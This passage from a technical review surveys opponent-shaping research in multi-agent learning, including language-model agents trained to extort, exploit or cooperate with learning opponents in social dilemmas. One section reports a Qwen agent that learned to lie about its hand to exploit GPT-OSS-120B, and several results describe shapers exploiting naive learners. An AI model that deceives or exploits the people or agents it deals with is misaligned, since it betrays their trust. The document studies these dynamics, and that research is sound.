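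The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma were 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. In stag hunt, they were 4 each if both hunted stag and 1 each if both hunted hare. If only one player hunted hare, that player got 3 and the other got 0. After training, every pair played 100 more games. The table shows average payoffs per round, mostly over five repetitions of the experiment.

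| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

(Matching pennies is a zero-sum game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In chicken, two naive learners averaged 2 only because each run ended with one player getting 3 and the other 1.)

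In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper almost always defected while its opponent almost always cooperated. The opponent earned 0.10, far below its security level of 1. This is also worse for the opponent than extortion, because no fixed policy can earn a leader more than 3⅔ in this game against a follower that plays a best response.

The shaper reached this outcome gradually. The opponent cooperated often at first, and the shaper sharply reduced its own cooperation. The shaper then cooperated at a steady, lower rate for a while, which was enough to keep the opponent cooperating, before slowly reducing its own cooperation to almost nothing. The opponent may have failed to escape because a learner that hardly ever defects gets very little experience of how much better defecting would be. The final games took place after training, so they don't show whether the opponent would eventually have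 learned to defect.

Garcia Segura and colleagues checked several other explanations. The shaper did about equally well against opponents that initially cooperated 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, although it had to reward the less cooperative ones for longer. Changing the wording and order of the prompts didn't remove the effect. The researchers also gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes within each episode, without training it as a shaper. In the prisoner's dilemma, both learners still ended up with a payoff of 1. In chicken, the learner with the count seemed to gain an advantage, but this disappeared when its opponent used different letters for its actions, which changed the opponent's initial tendencies.

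The same method greatly helped the opponent in stag hunt. Without a shaper, 90% of runs ended with both players hunting hare. With a shaper, both players consistently learned to hunt stag and earned an average reward of 3.96 each.

To get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues had to change the shaper's reward. They gave the shaper 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation and left the opponent's payoffs unchanged. The opponent then averaged 2.86, close to the 3 it would get from constant mutual cooperation. The shaper averaged 5.88 with the bonus, so its payoff in the original game would have been about 3.

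Another option considered was to reward the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. Cooperating would then always give the shaper more in the current round, even against a defector (4 instead of 2), so punishing the opponent would reduce the shaper's own reward in that round. In the one-round game with this reward, the equilibrium is for the shaper to cooperate and the opponent to defect. The bonus for mutual cooperation avoids this because the shaper still earns more by defecting against a defector (1 instead of 0), which makes its threat to punish credible.

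These experiments used one small model and two-action games, with no conversation between the players. They show that a language model can learn to shape another that keeps training on their interactions. They didn't test how strongly larger models could influence each other, or whether being able to negotiate would help the opponent or the shaper.

### What decides between exploitation and mutual gain

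Whether shaping helps the opponent depends mostly on the shaper's payoffs. In stag hunt, the shaper's best outcome is also the opponent's, so even a selfish shaper benefits from leading both players there. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper does best by defecting while the opponent cooperates. Garcia Segura and colleagues used the same model and the same kind of opponent in both games, and the opponent gained 2.66 per round in stag hunt but lost 0.90 per round in the prisoner's dilemma.

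When the shaper would gain from exploitation, the outcome depends on how well the opponent can defend itself. A best response guarantees the opponent its security level, but a slow learner can fall below it. A simple defence is to switch to the strategy that guarantees this level whenever that happens, as Powers and Shoham's algorithm does. ShapeLLM's opponent could have received about 1 instead of 0.10 this way, though it would still be open to extortion.

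A more capable shaper can leave its opponent worse off. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner received a payoff of −1.3 against the Good Shepherd's fixed policy but −2.8 against the more flexible SHAPER. A designer who wants both players to gain could therefore restrict the shaper to one policy per trial, but the shaper then could not adapt to unfamiliar opponents.

The more direct solution is to change what the shaper maximises. Suppose its reward in ShapeLLM's prisoner's dilemma is its own payoff plus w times the opponent's. It then prefers mutual cooperation (3 + 3w) to exploiting the opponent (4) only if w is above one third. But above one third, it also gets more reward from cooperating with a defector than from defecting, which weakens its threat to defect, as maximising the sum of payoffs does. A bonus given only when the opponent gets at least an agreed minimum wouldn't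 have this drawback. The designer would need to know the opponent's payoffs to calculate that bonus, even though the shaper can learn to exploit the opponent without knowing them.

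## Training through the opponent's best response or values

A shaper that looks one learning step ahead may be exploited by an opponent that takes hundreds, and a shaper that trains on the opponent's entire learning process needs a huge number of practice games. Another approach is to model the result of the opponent's learning instead of the individual steps. An opponent that pursues its own payoff will come to prefer actions that increase it, whatever its learning rule, so a shaper that can work out how its own policy affects those preferences doesn't need to predict each learning step.

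### A network that plays the best response

Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Shaping*, train an agent against an opponent that has already finished adapting. In the notation of the LOLA formulas, the agent's parameters θ₁ should maximise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂\*), where θ₂\* is the opponent's policy that maximises V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

This is the leader's problem from the payoff-table games, with neural networks in place of the table. Finding a new best response after every small change to the agent would take far too long. Aghajohari and colleagues therefore train one network, the detective, to approximate the best response to any agent it meets. Each iteration has four steps:

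1. Pick an earlier version of the agent from a store, add a little noise to its parameters, and train the detective to earn as much as it can against this version.
2. Play the current agent against the detective, and update the agent to increase the agent's own payoff.
3. Play the agent against a copy of itself, and update it again.
4. Add the current agent to the store.

The detective uses short simulations to get information about the agent it is facing. For each action the detective could take, a stand-in opponent takes that action and then moves at random for four steps against the agent. The detective receives the stand-in's average payoff over 16 such trials. If the agent retaliates when someone takes its coin, for example, the average for that action will be lower.

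The agent's update in the second step follows the direction

R₁ · Σ [∇₁ log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) + ∇₁ log π₂(bₜ | π₁, sₜ)],

averaged over many games. R₁ is the agent's total payoff in a game, and aₜ and bₜ are the agent's and the detective's actions in state sₜ. The first term is the one in REINFORCE. The second measures how a change in the agent's policy would change the probability of the detective's action. An ordinary opponent model would make this term zero, but the detective takes the agent's policy as an input. The term does the same job as dq/dp in the calculation for two naive learners.

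An opponent that keeps training against a finished agent should end up close to a best response. If the best response is to cooperate, further training won't help the opponent exploit the agent. LOLA and POLA lack this protection because they look ahead only a limited number of steps, and the opponent may find a profitable way to defect after that. The protection depends on how accurate the detective is, and it doesn't cover opponents that accept a loss in order to lead.

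### What the self-play step adds

Without the third step, self-play, the method produces a selfish leader. Aghajohari and colleagues show this in a six-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1, −3, 0 and −2, where an exhaustive search over the opponent's moves replaces the detective. The agent learned tit-for-tat with self-play, but without it learned to defect in the first round and then copy the opponent.

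The best response to either policy is to cooperate for five rounds and defect in the last. This gives the following totals.

| Agent's policy | Agent's payoff against a best response | Opponent's payoff | Payoff of each of two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | −8 | −5 | −6 |
| Defect first, then copy | −7 | −7 | −12 |

Opening with a defection raises the agent's payoff by 1 and lowers the opponent's by 2, and a best responder accepts this loss. However, two copies of this policy defect against each other for the whole game. The self-play step penalises the agent for this, so tit-for-tat is the better policy unless the step has very little weight.

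In other runs without self-play, which used exact payoffs instead of estimates from sampled games, the agent learned a policy similar to zero-determinant extortion. Self-play therefore helps the opponent as well as the agent's copies.

Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in a symmetric game, this step has the same effect as training both copies on the sum of their payoffs. In a symmetric zero-sum game, it has no effect. An agent trained only on the summed payoffs has no reason to retaliate, but this agent must also do well against the detective, which would exploit an unconditional cooperator.

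### Results in the Coin Game

The researchers also compared their agents with POLA agents in the Coin Game. One opponent used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game before each move and so approximates a best response. This opponent cooperated fully with the Best Response Shaping agents. Against POLA agents, it earned more by sometimes defecting than it would have by always cooperating.

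| Average return | Best Response Shaping | POLA | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a copy of itself | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Against a constant defector | −0.11 | −0.03 | −0.31 |

POLA did better against the constant defector, but it retaliated less reliably when POLA and Best Response Shaping agents played each other. After a round in which it had cooperated and its opponent had defected, the POLA agent defected next in 22 of 72 cases, compared with 798 of 950 for the Best Response Shaping agent.

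Removing the self-play step again hurt the opponent, a tree-search player. It still did better than a constant defector would have, but earned considerably less than it did against agents trained with self-play.

The comparison used only three training runs for Best Response Shaping and six for POLA. Tree search also only approximates the best response. Each run took 48 hours on a high-end graphics processor, although the game uses a 3 × 3 grid. Aghajohari and colleagues warn that earlier versions of the agent may be too similar to prepare the detective for more complex games, and that extending the method to more than two players isn't straightforward.

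### Influencing the opponent's estimates of value

*LOQA* (2024) presents a cheaper method, Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness, which replaces the detective with a formula. It assumes that the opponent chooses each action b in state s with probability

π₂(b | s) = exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ exp Q₂(s, b′),

where the sum is over all the opponent's possible actions b′. Q₂(s, b) is the opponent's Q-value for action b, which depends on how the agent will respond.

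Suppose the opponent's estimates are 30 for cooperating and 29.3 for defecting, as they were for the Q-learner with memory that played Godfather. According to the formula, it cooperates 67% of the time. If the agent punished defection enough to lower its value by 1, the opponent would cooperate 85% of the time. If the agent cooperated unconditionally, defecting would be worth 2 more than cooperating, and the opponent would cooperate only 12% of the time. The agent can therefore calculate how a change in its policy would affect the opponent's choices, without simulating a learning step.

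The training loop is close to ordinary reinforcement learning. In each iteration, the program runs both policies, uses the resulting payoffs to improve its estimates of each player's values, and updates the policies. The policy update shapes the opponent by including the agent's effect on the opponent's action probabilities.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) explains a shortcut in that update. LOQA considers only the agent's effect on the value of the action the opponent actually took, because the recorded game provides an estimate of that value. The effect on the action's log-probability is then (1 − π₂) times the effect on its value, so the agent can do little to make an action more likely if the opponent was already almost certain to take it. LOQA also has to sum over all the opponent's possible actions, which becomes intractable when actions are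 continuous, as with the size of a bid.

### Deriving Advantage Alignment

Duque and colleagues simplified the calculation further by using each player's advantage, which is the total payoff the player can expect once both have chosen their actions minus the total it could expect before that. A positive advantage means the round went better than expected.

Their derivation assumes that each player learns to maximise its own expected payoff and that the opponent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ₂), where β measures how strongly the action's value, Q₂, determines the choice.

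1. Write down the agent's policy gradient. Because the opponent's choices depend on the agent's policy, each round t adds a shaping term, A₁(t) ∇₁ log π₂(bₜ | sₜ), where A₁(t) is the agent's advantage.
2. Replace log π₂ with βQ₂, ignoring the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The shaping term becomes βA₁(t) ∇₁Q₂(sₜ, bₜ). If the round went well for the agent, the agent should therefore make what the opponent did in that round more valuable to the opponent.
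3. Work out how the agent can do this through its later actions. An action in a later round makes the opponent's earlier choice more valuable if that later round goes well for the opponent, which A₂ measures.
4. Collect all the terms that affect the same action by the agent.

The result is an ordinary policy gradient in which the following quantity replaces the agent's advantage:

A\*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)] · A₂(t), summing over all earlier rounds k < t.

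The sum in brackets measures how well recent rounds have gone for the agent. The extra term reinforces actions that benefit the opponent if this sum is positive and actions that harm the opponent if it is negative.

### How the extra term produces reciprocity

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 shows the effect. Suppose both players cooperate half the time, so each expects 2.25 per round. For simplicity, the calculation includes only the immediate payoffs and one earlier round, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1.

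If both players cooperated in the last round, the agent got 3, an advantage of 0.75. If the agent cooperated and the opponent defected, the agent got 0, an advantage of −2.25. The extra term multiplies the agent's advantage from that round by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and by the opponent's advantage in the current round, which averages 1.75 if the agent cooperates now and −1.75 if it defects.

| Last round | Agent's action now | Own advantage | Extra term | Total |
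|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | −0.75 | 0.81 × 0.75 × 1.75 = 1.06 | 0.31 |
| Both cooperated | Defect | 0.75 | 0.81 × 0.75 × (−1.75) = −1.06 | −0.31 |
| Only the opponent defected | Cooperate | −0.75 | 0.81 × (−2.25) × 1.75 = −3.19 | −3.94 |
| Only the opponent defected | Defect | 0.75 | 0.81 × (−2.25) × (−1.75) = 3.19 | 3.94 |

An ordinary learner would defect more in both situations, because it uses only its own advantage. The modified update makes the agent cooperate more after the good round and defect more after the bad one. In the two remaining cases, it also pushes the agent to copy the opponent's last action, so the agent learns tit-for-tat. If β were below about 0.71, the extra term would be too weak to encourage cooperation even after the good round.

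Duque and colleagues found that agents trained in 16-round games learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. They also proved that the extra term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so the method doesn't disturb an equilibrium the players have already reached, even a bad one. If both players always defect, nothing goes better or worse than expected, and the extra term gives neither of them a reason to cooperate.

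The method takes little more computation than ordinary training, because it only multiplies and adds advantages that the program has already estimated. Duque and colleagues could therefore use it in Commons Harvest, a seven-player game with pixel images as input. The players eat apples, which grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two greedy agents. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a baseline trained to exploit others scores 1, the method's agents scored 1.63 and the next-best method 0.94. These scores come from the best of ten training runs, so they don't show how well a typical run would do.

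### Language models that become greedy

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether language models need this kind of training. Language models learn from human text and often start out fairly cooperative, so they might avoid the mutual defection that smaller networks reach. The researchers used three games of ten rounds each.

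- **Prisoner's dilemma:** The payoffs are 3, 0, 5 and 1. The prompt calls the actions A and B and doesn't name the game, so that the models can't simply recall the usual advice.
- **Split No-Comm:** The players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. Each player values each type of item at either 1 or 10, and both can see all the values. They simultaneously state how many of each item they want. If their claims exceed the number available, they share the items in proportion to their claims.
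- **Trust-and-Split:** The players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message and then makes a claim. The game reveals both hands and claims after the round, which exposes any lies.

In Trust-and-Split, the two players do best by reporting their hands honestly and giving all the coins to the player who values them more. That player gets 100 and the other gets 0. Since each player has the higher value about half the time, both average 50 per round. If both always claim all ten coins, they get five each and average 27.5. Claiming all ten coins is never worse within a single round, so 27.5 is also the security level.

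Piche and colleagues first trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models against copies of themselves using a standard method that rewards each agent for its own payoff. Every model became greedy in every game. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins, so honest communication alone didn't lead to cooperation.

### Advantage Alignment for language models

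To apply Advantage Alignment to these games, Piche and colleagues changed two parts of the training. First, they estimated advantages by playing several complete games with the same random seed and comparing each game's payoff with the average of the others. They did this instead of using a separate network, because such networks are often unreliable for language models. Second, each agent played half its games against earlier versions of itself.

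They trained the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct eight times in each game. They then paired the resulting agents with one another, with cooperators and with greedy agents (called "defectors" in the following table). In Trust-and-Split, both types of partner were also language models, with the cooperators trained to maximise the sum of both payoffs and the defectors trained to maximise only their own.

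| Average payoff per round | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two aligned agents, each | 109.8 | 41.6 |
| Aligned agent and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Aligned agent and defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two defectors, each | 82.5 | 27.5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, aligned agents earned close to 3 per round with one another and with constant cooperators. Against constant defectors, they cooperated in the first round and then defected.

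Both players did better when two aligned agents met than when two greedy agents did. An unconditional cooperator also did better with an aligned agent than a defector does with another defector, so the outcome was mutually beneficial even by the stricter standard. But the aligned agents took advantage of cooperators. In Trust-and-Split, a cooperator averaged 37.1 with an aligned agent and 49.9 with another cooperator. The training rewards an agent for responding to good treatment, but the agent has little reason to be fair to a partner that never retaliates.

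Prompting was a weaker alternative. Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained what this meant in each game. The model did this reasonably well in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the other two games it cooperated less reliably than the aligned agents.

### New learners against fixed agents

Piche and colleagues also trained a new Qwen agent to maximise its own payoff in Trust-and-Split against a partner that didn't learn. When the partner was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the new agent did poorly at first but began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. The new agent sometimes claimed that its losing hand was the winning one. It might say, for example, that scissors beat rock, so GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims, even though the rules of rock-paper-scissors are well known.

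GPT-OSS-120B ran at low reasoning effort, so the result doesn't show that it would make the same mistake at a higher setting. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, had a similar outcome.

On average over eight runs, the new learner couldn't gain an advantage over an aligned agent and learned to cooperate with it. This is the most direct evidence that the aligned agents lead, because the learner was trained only to increase its own payoff and did so by cooperating. It doesn't prove that cooperation is the best response, since another learner might have found a better one.

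### Which parts of the method matter

Piche and colleagues removed one component at a time and trained each version three times. The table gives the average payoff per round when each agent plays a copy of itself.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No games against earlier versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison between games with the same seed | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
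| No alignment term (β = 0) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

The alignment term was necessary in all three games. Playing against earlier versions mattered most in Split No-Comm, where agents trained without it became greedy. Comparing games with the same seed mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where luck and free-form messages make payoffs noisy. Without this comparison, the agents hardly improved on the untrained model. In the prisoner's dilemma, only the players' choices are random, so removing the comparison has no effect.

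The alignment term can also be too strong. At high β, it outweighed the agent's own payoff, and agents could increase the term by making their own advantages negative. Piche and colleagues therefore chose the smallest β that reliably prevented greedy outcomes. This was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split, so a designer would probably have to adjust β for each new game.

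### Limits of the language-model results

Training requires the other agent's advantages, and computing them in practice requires access to its rewards. This is easy when one laboratory trains both agents, but a company usually can't see the rewards of a competitor's agent. After training, the agent acts only on what it observes in the game, so it can play against unfamiliar agents. How well it leads them depends on whether their payoffs resemble those of its training partners.

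Training was also unreliable. In both Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended with greedy agents. Piche and colleagues trace these failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model used to generate text and those the training program calculated. The mismatch led to poor updates, and the models began to ignore the required output format. A designer can detect a greedy agent by testing it before use, but would have to plan for failed runs.

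The method also failed to transfer to another model family. Piche and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B Instruct on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen. In all three runs, its outputs became increasingly random after about 400 steps and ended up malformed. They hadn't tuned the settings for Olmo, so the failure may be due more to the settings than to the method.

### An application to climate investment

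Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulated economy with five companies and three investors. Over 100 simulated years, companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. Extreme heat, heavy rain and drought destroy capital, and their probability depends on how much all the companies have spent on prevention. Each company pays for its own prevention but shares the benefit with the others.

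Duque and colleagues found that the simulation's standard settings didn't produce the intended social dilemma, in which individually rational choices leave everyone worse off. Even when investors cared about almost nothing except companies' environmental scores, the outcome barely changed. They proved for a simplified version that a dilemma exists only if prevention is moderately effective. If it is too weak, spending on it makes everyone poorer, and if it is strong enough, selfish companies pay for it anyway. In the full simulation, they obtained a clear dilemma by making prevention 70 times as effective as in the original.

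With this change, agents trained with Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than ordinary learners, including those whose investors received extra rewards for favouring environmentally responsible companies. They reached the same final climate risk while spending less on prevention, because they spent when risk was rising and shared the cost. Capital was also more evenly distributed among the companies.

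Training every agent on the sum of all payoffs also achieved this result with up to two companies and two investors, but it failed in larger economies, probably because each agent's effect on the total became too hard to detect. Advantage Alignment still worked with ten companies and ten investors.

Duque and colleagues suggest that this success comes partly from value estimates that lag behind while the agents are improving, so rounds tend to go better than expected. The sum of past advantages is then positive on average, and the extra term favours actions that help the other players, regardless of what those players did before. The effect fades as the estimates catch up, but by then the agents may have avoided the bad equilibrium. If so, early cooperation depends on how the program estimates advantages as well as on reciprocity.

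We can infer little about real climate policy from the results, because the researchers had to change the effectiveness of prevention so much to create the dilemma. The results also don't show whether one company could lead others that learn in the ordinary way, because all the companies used the same training method and shared one set of parameters. The investors shared another set.

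## When both players try to lead

When two Bullies play chicken, each gets 1. If one gives way, it gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. A designer who expects an agent to meet another leader therefore has to decide how stubborn to make it. Littman and Stone's average payoffs for chicken illustrate the choice between Bully and a memoryless Q-learner, with the first player's payoff listed first.

| | Other player uses Bully | Other player uses Q-learning |
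|---|---|---|
| Bully | 1, 1 | 3.375, 1.475 |
| Q-learning | 1.475, 3.375 | 2.45, 2.45 |

Choosing between Bully and a learning algorithm is itself a game of chicken, because each is the best reply to the other. If many designers chose independently until both choices had the same average payoff, about two thirds of them would use Bully. That average payoff would be 1.81, below the 2.45 that two Q-learners get.

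A player that can't learn, or seems unable to, leaves all the adapting to its opponent. When both players can learn, they therefore compete to adapt last. Extortion has the same problem when both players try it. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma each use the zero-determinant strategy that makes their own gain over mutual defection three times the other's. If the gains are g₁ and g₂, then g₁ = 3g₂ and g₂ = 3g₁, so both gains must be zero. Each player gets the mutual defection payoff of 1, although either could get 1.91 by giving in to the other's extortion.

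### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Two extortioners stay in this deadlock only if neither changes its strategy. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) found that if both keep learning, they can end up cooperating. This can happen because each player's extortionate strategy rewards the other for cooperating.

For example, if both players use the strategy with a factor of 3, they both keep defecting after a mutual defection. Suppose the first player occasionally cooperates instead.

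1. In that round it gets 0, which is 1 less than under mutual defection, and the other player gets 5.
2. The other player's strategy responds to being cooperated with by cooperating with probability 7/13. If it does, the first player gets 5.
3. The first player may then cooperate in turn, also with probability 7/13, and the two continue to alternate until one of them fails to respond.

Averaged over all possible outcomes, one offer increases the first player's total payoff by 1.625 and the other player's by 4.875. The other player still gains three times as much, but the first player also gains, so a learner that follows its own payoff will make more offers. The same is true of the other player. Against a constant defector, an offer would lower the player's payoff by 1 and bring nothing back.

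Extortion therefore has to come first. Two players that always defect have no reason to change, while two extortioners do.

### A policy gradient for a learning opponent

Meulemans and colleagues developed COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients) to train such leaders. As in M-FOS and SHAPER, the agent plays many episodes against an opponent that learns between them, and the agent remembers all the episodes. COALA-PG differs in how it assigns credit to each action during training.

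A naive learner normally plays a batch of B games in parallel and then makes one update based on all of them. A single action by the shaper has only a small influence on that update, roughly 1/B of the total. But the update changes how the opponent plays in all B games from then on. COALA-PG accounts for both facts by weighting the gradient of each action's log-probability by

(1/B) × (payoff in the rest of this episode, in this game + payoff in all later episodes, in all B games)

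and summing the results over all actions in all the games.

Suppose that the batch size B is 16, and that defecting now gains the shaper 1 in the current game but makes the opponent slightly less cooperative, which loses the shaper 0.1 in each of 16 later games. The shaper gains 1 and loses 1.6, so it should not defect. COALA-PG gives defecting a weight of (1 − 1.6)/16 = −0.0375, which discourages it. Meulemans and colleagues show that M-FOS leaves out the factor 1/B for the current episode, so its weight would be 1 − 1.6/16 = 0.9, which strongly encourages defection. The larger the batch, the more M-FOS overweights the immediate payoff relative to the effect on the opponent.

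COALA-PG needs neither the opponent's parameters nor its learning rule, and it avoids the gradient of a gradient that LOLA uses. Its estimates are also unbiased, meaning correct on average.

### Which training partners produce cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues first studied a prisoner's dilemma simple enough that they could calculate exact gradients. Each player received 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting alone and −1 for cooperating alone. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, as in the LOLA experiments. The outcome depended on which agents trained together.

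| Training partners | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Naive learners only | The agent learns to extort them, even if it starts by always defecting |
| Naive learners first, then another extortioner | Both extortioners become cooperative |
| A mixture of naive learners and other leaders | The leaders cooperate with one another |
| Other leaders only | The leaders can't escape mutual defection |

The first row resembles the results for earlier shapers, and the policies were close to zero-determinant extortion. The result in the last row is less obvious because these agents were the most capable. But an agent that meets only other leaders never sees an opponent learn during the period it can observe, so it can't learn from experience that treating an opponent well makes that opponent more cooperative.

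In the mixed group of leaders and naive learners, always defecting is no longer an equilibrium. A constant defector can do better by sometimes cooperating after it defected and its opponent cooperated, because this rewards naive learners for cooperating. Once the leaders reward cooperation, they also have a reason to cooperate with one another. Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium either, because slightly different policies shape naive learners faster. The agents that moved away from tit-for-tat still cooperated fully with each other.

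This account also explains why, in experiments, pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but earned little when they looked many steps ahead. A LOLA agent simulates naive learning steps by its opponent, starting from the opponent's actual policy. After one or two steps, the simulated opponent is still much like the real one, so the agent prepares for both a learner and a fellow leader. After 20 steps, the simulated opponent has become an ordinary naive learner, and only the incentive to extort is left. One of the 20-step policies extorted a new naive learner into cooperating, so the agents hadn't simply learned to defect. Mixing in the ordinary gradient, which treats the opponent as fixed, improved the result; at 20 steps, that gradient had 60% of the weight.

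Looking further ahead can therefore make a leader worse at playing against other leaders. A leader also has to train against opponents that don't give way.

### Results with neural networks

Meulemans and colleagues then trained recurrent neural networks on a version of the game with ten-round episodes. Each naive learner updated its policy after each of 20 episodes, using a batch of 16 games. In the mixed group, three quarters of each leader's opponents were naive learners and the rest were other leaders. The leaders weren't told which kind they were facing.

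Leaders trained with COALA-PG cooperated with one another, but the whole group defected under the M-FOS update or an ordinary policy gradient that ignored the parallel games. The COALA-PG agents also defected when Meulemans and colleagues removed the naive learners from the group. LOLA's update led to cooperation too.

The naive learners did less well. COALA-PG agents trained only against them first got them to defect less, then exploited their cooperation towards the end of the 20 episodes. This resembles what M-FOS did to naive learners in the exact version of the game. The naive learners used to train the leaders can be discarded afterwards, but a real opponent that learns in the same way would be exploited too.

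The second test was CleanUp-lite, a game on a 5 × 4 grid with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. A player earns a reward of 1 for each apple it picks. Dirt keeps appearing in the river, and apples stop growing when there are three or more patches, so someone has to clean, but each player earns more if the other does it. A player can also zap its opponent, freezing the opponent for five steps.

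Leaders trained against naive learners got them to do more of the cleaning and less of the zapping. The naive learners still earned more than they did against agents trained with other shaping methods, because a cleaner river produced more apples. In the mixed group, the leaders zapped each other less and shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained with those methods. These results come from five training runs per method, and they compare the naive learners' earnings with what they earned against other shapers, not with a game in which nobody leads.

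### Agents that learn within a single game

In COALA-PG's training, naive learners update quickly and leaders update slowly, and the designer decides which agent is which. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removed this division by using in-context learning, in which a neural network adapts to what it has seen without changing its parameters. An agent that infers and adjusts to its opponent's policy during a game behaves like a fast learner, so another agent can lead it within that game. Between games, training changes both agents' parameters slowly. Each agent can therefore be a follower on the short timescale and a leader on the long one.

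The game was the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1, −1, 2 and 0, repeated for 100 rounds. Each agent was a small recurrent network that observed the whole game so far. It played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent, whose five probabilities of cooperating were drawn at random. It was not told which kind of opponent it faced.

Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement, trains a network to predict the next observation, reward and action. To choose a move, the agent simulates 15 rounds ahead with this network and estimates the value Q of each action. It then picks action a with a probability proportional to

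p(a) × exp(βQ(a)),

where p(a) is the network's prediction of what the agent itself would do, and β sets how strongly the estimated value shifts that prediction. The agent plays a batch of games this way, retrains the network on all the games so far, and repeats. The network starts with 200,000 games between random fixed policies.

In ten runs, agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with each other. Neither method includes a term for the opponent's learning. Weis and colleagues then changed the training in two ways, and each change led to mutual defection.

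- **No random opponents:** The agents played only against another learning agent, so they had no need to find out what sort of opponent they were facing.
- **Identified opponents:** The agents still met the full mixture, but at the start of each game they received a fixed opponent's probabilities or a signal that the opponent was a learning agent.

The second result is more informative, because the agents met the same variety of opponents as before. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can use a separate policy for that case, such as always defecting, and has no reason to adapt during the game. An opponent then can't gain by rewarding it, so both players earn less even though they have more information.

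### What the three-step test shows

To check this explanation, Weis and colleagues built up the process one step at a time.

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed policies. It learned to identify its opponent and move to a best response during the game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. They paired two of the extortioners and continued training. Both became more cooperative, within each game and from one stage of training to the next.

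The second step shows how much a follower loses by adapting. With Predictive Policy Improvement, the extortioner earned about 0.9 per round, more than its opponent but slightly less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. With A2C, it earned about 1.25, which under the payoff table leaves the opponent at most 0.5, half the payoff from mutual cooperation. The A2C agent also behaved irregularly, which suggests to Weis and colleagues that it had found a weakness in its particular opponent instead of a general form of extortion.

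The third step was less reliable than the first two. Pairs of extortioners moved to cooperation with Predictive Policy Improvement. With A2C, they moved towards it at first, but some pairs later fell back to mutual defection, depending on the random seed. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

The test shows that each step can lead to the next, but it doesn't prove that agents in the full mixture go through the steps in this order. A snapshot from partway through training supports that order. At that point, the agents tried to extort each other early in a game and cooperated more later in it. They also defected heavily against fixed opponents that didn't reciprocate, so an unconditional cooperator could expect little cooperation from them.

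When Piche and colleagues trained language models with ordinary reinforcement learning against copies of themselves, the models became greedy, as agents did here without random opponents. Weis and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models could become cooperative through ordinary training with varied partners, because they have seen many kinds of behaviour and already learn in context, but their own evidence comes from a network with 128 hidden units playing one game.

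The prisoner's dilemma is also a favourable case because it has one obvious cooperative outcome and a leader can extort a follower only by rewarding cooperation. In chicken, a leader can get its best outcome by defecting unconditionally. Two Bullies that started to learn would both yield a little, since yielding has a higher payoff than crashing. But as soon as one cooperated more than half the time, the other would do better by defecting again, so one would probably end up bullying the other. Results in CleanUp-lite suggest that the mechanism works beyond payoff tables, but they don't cover a game where the leaders prefer different cooperative outcomes.

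### Leaders with different ideas of fairness

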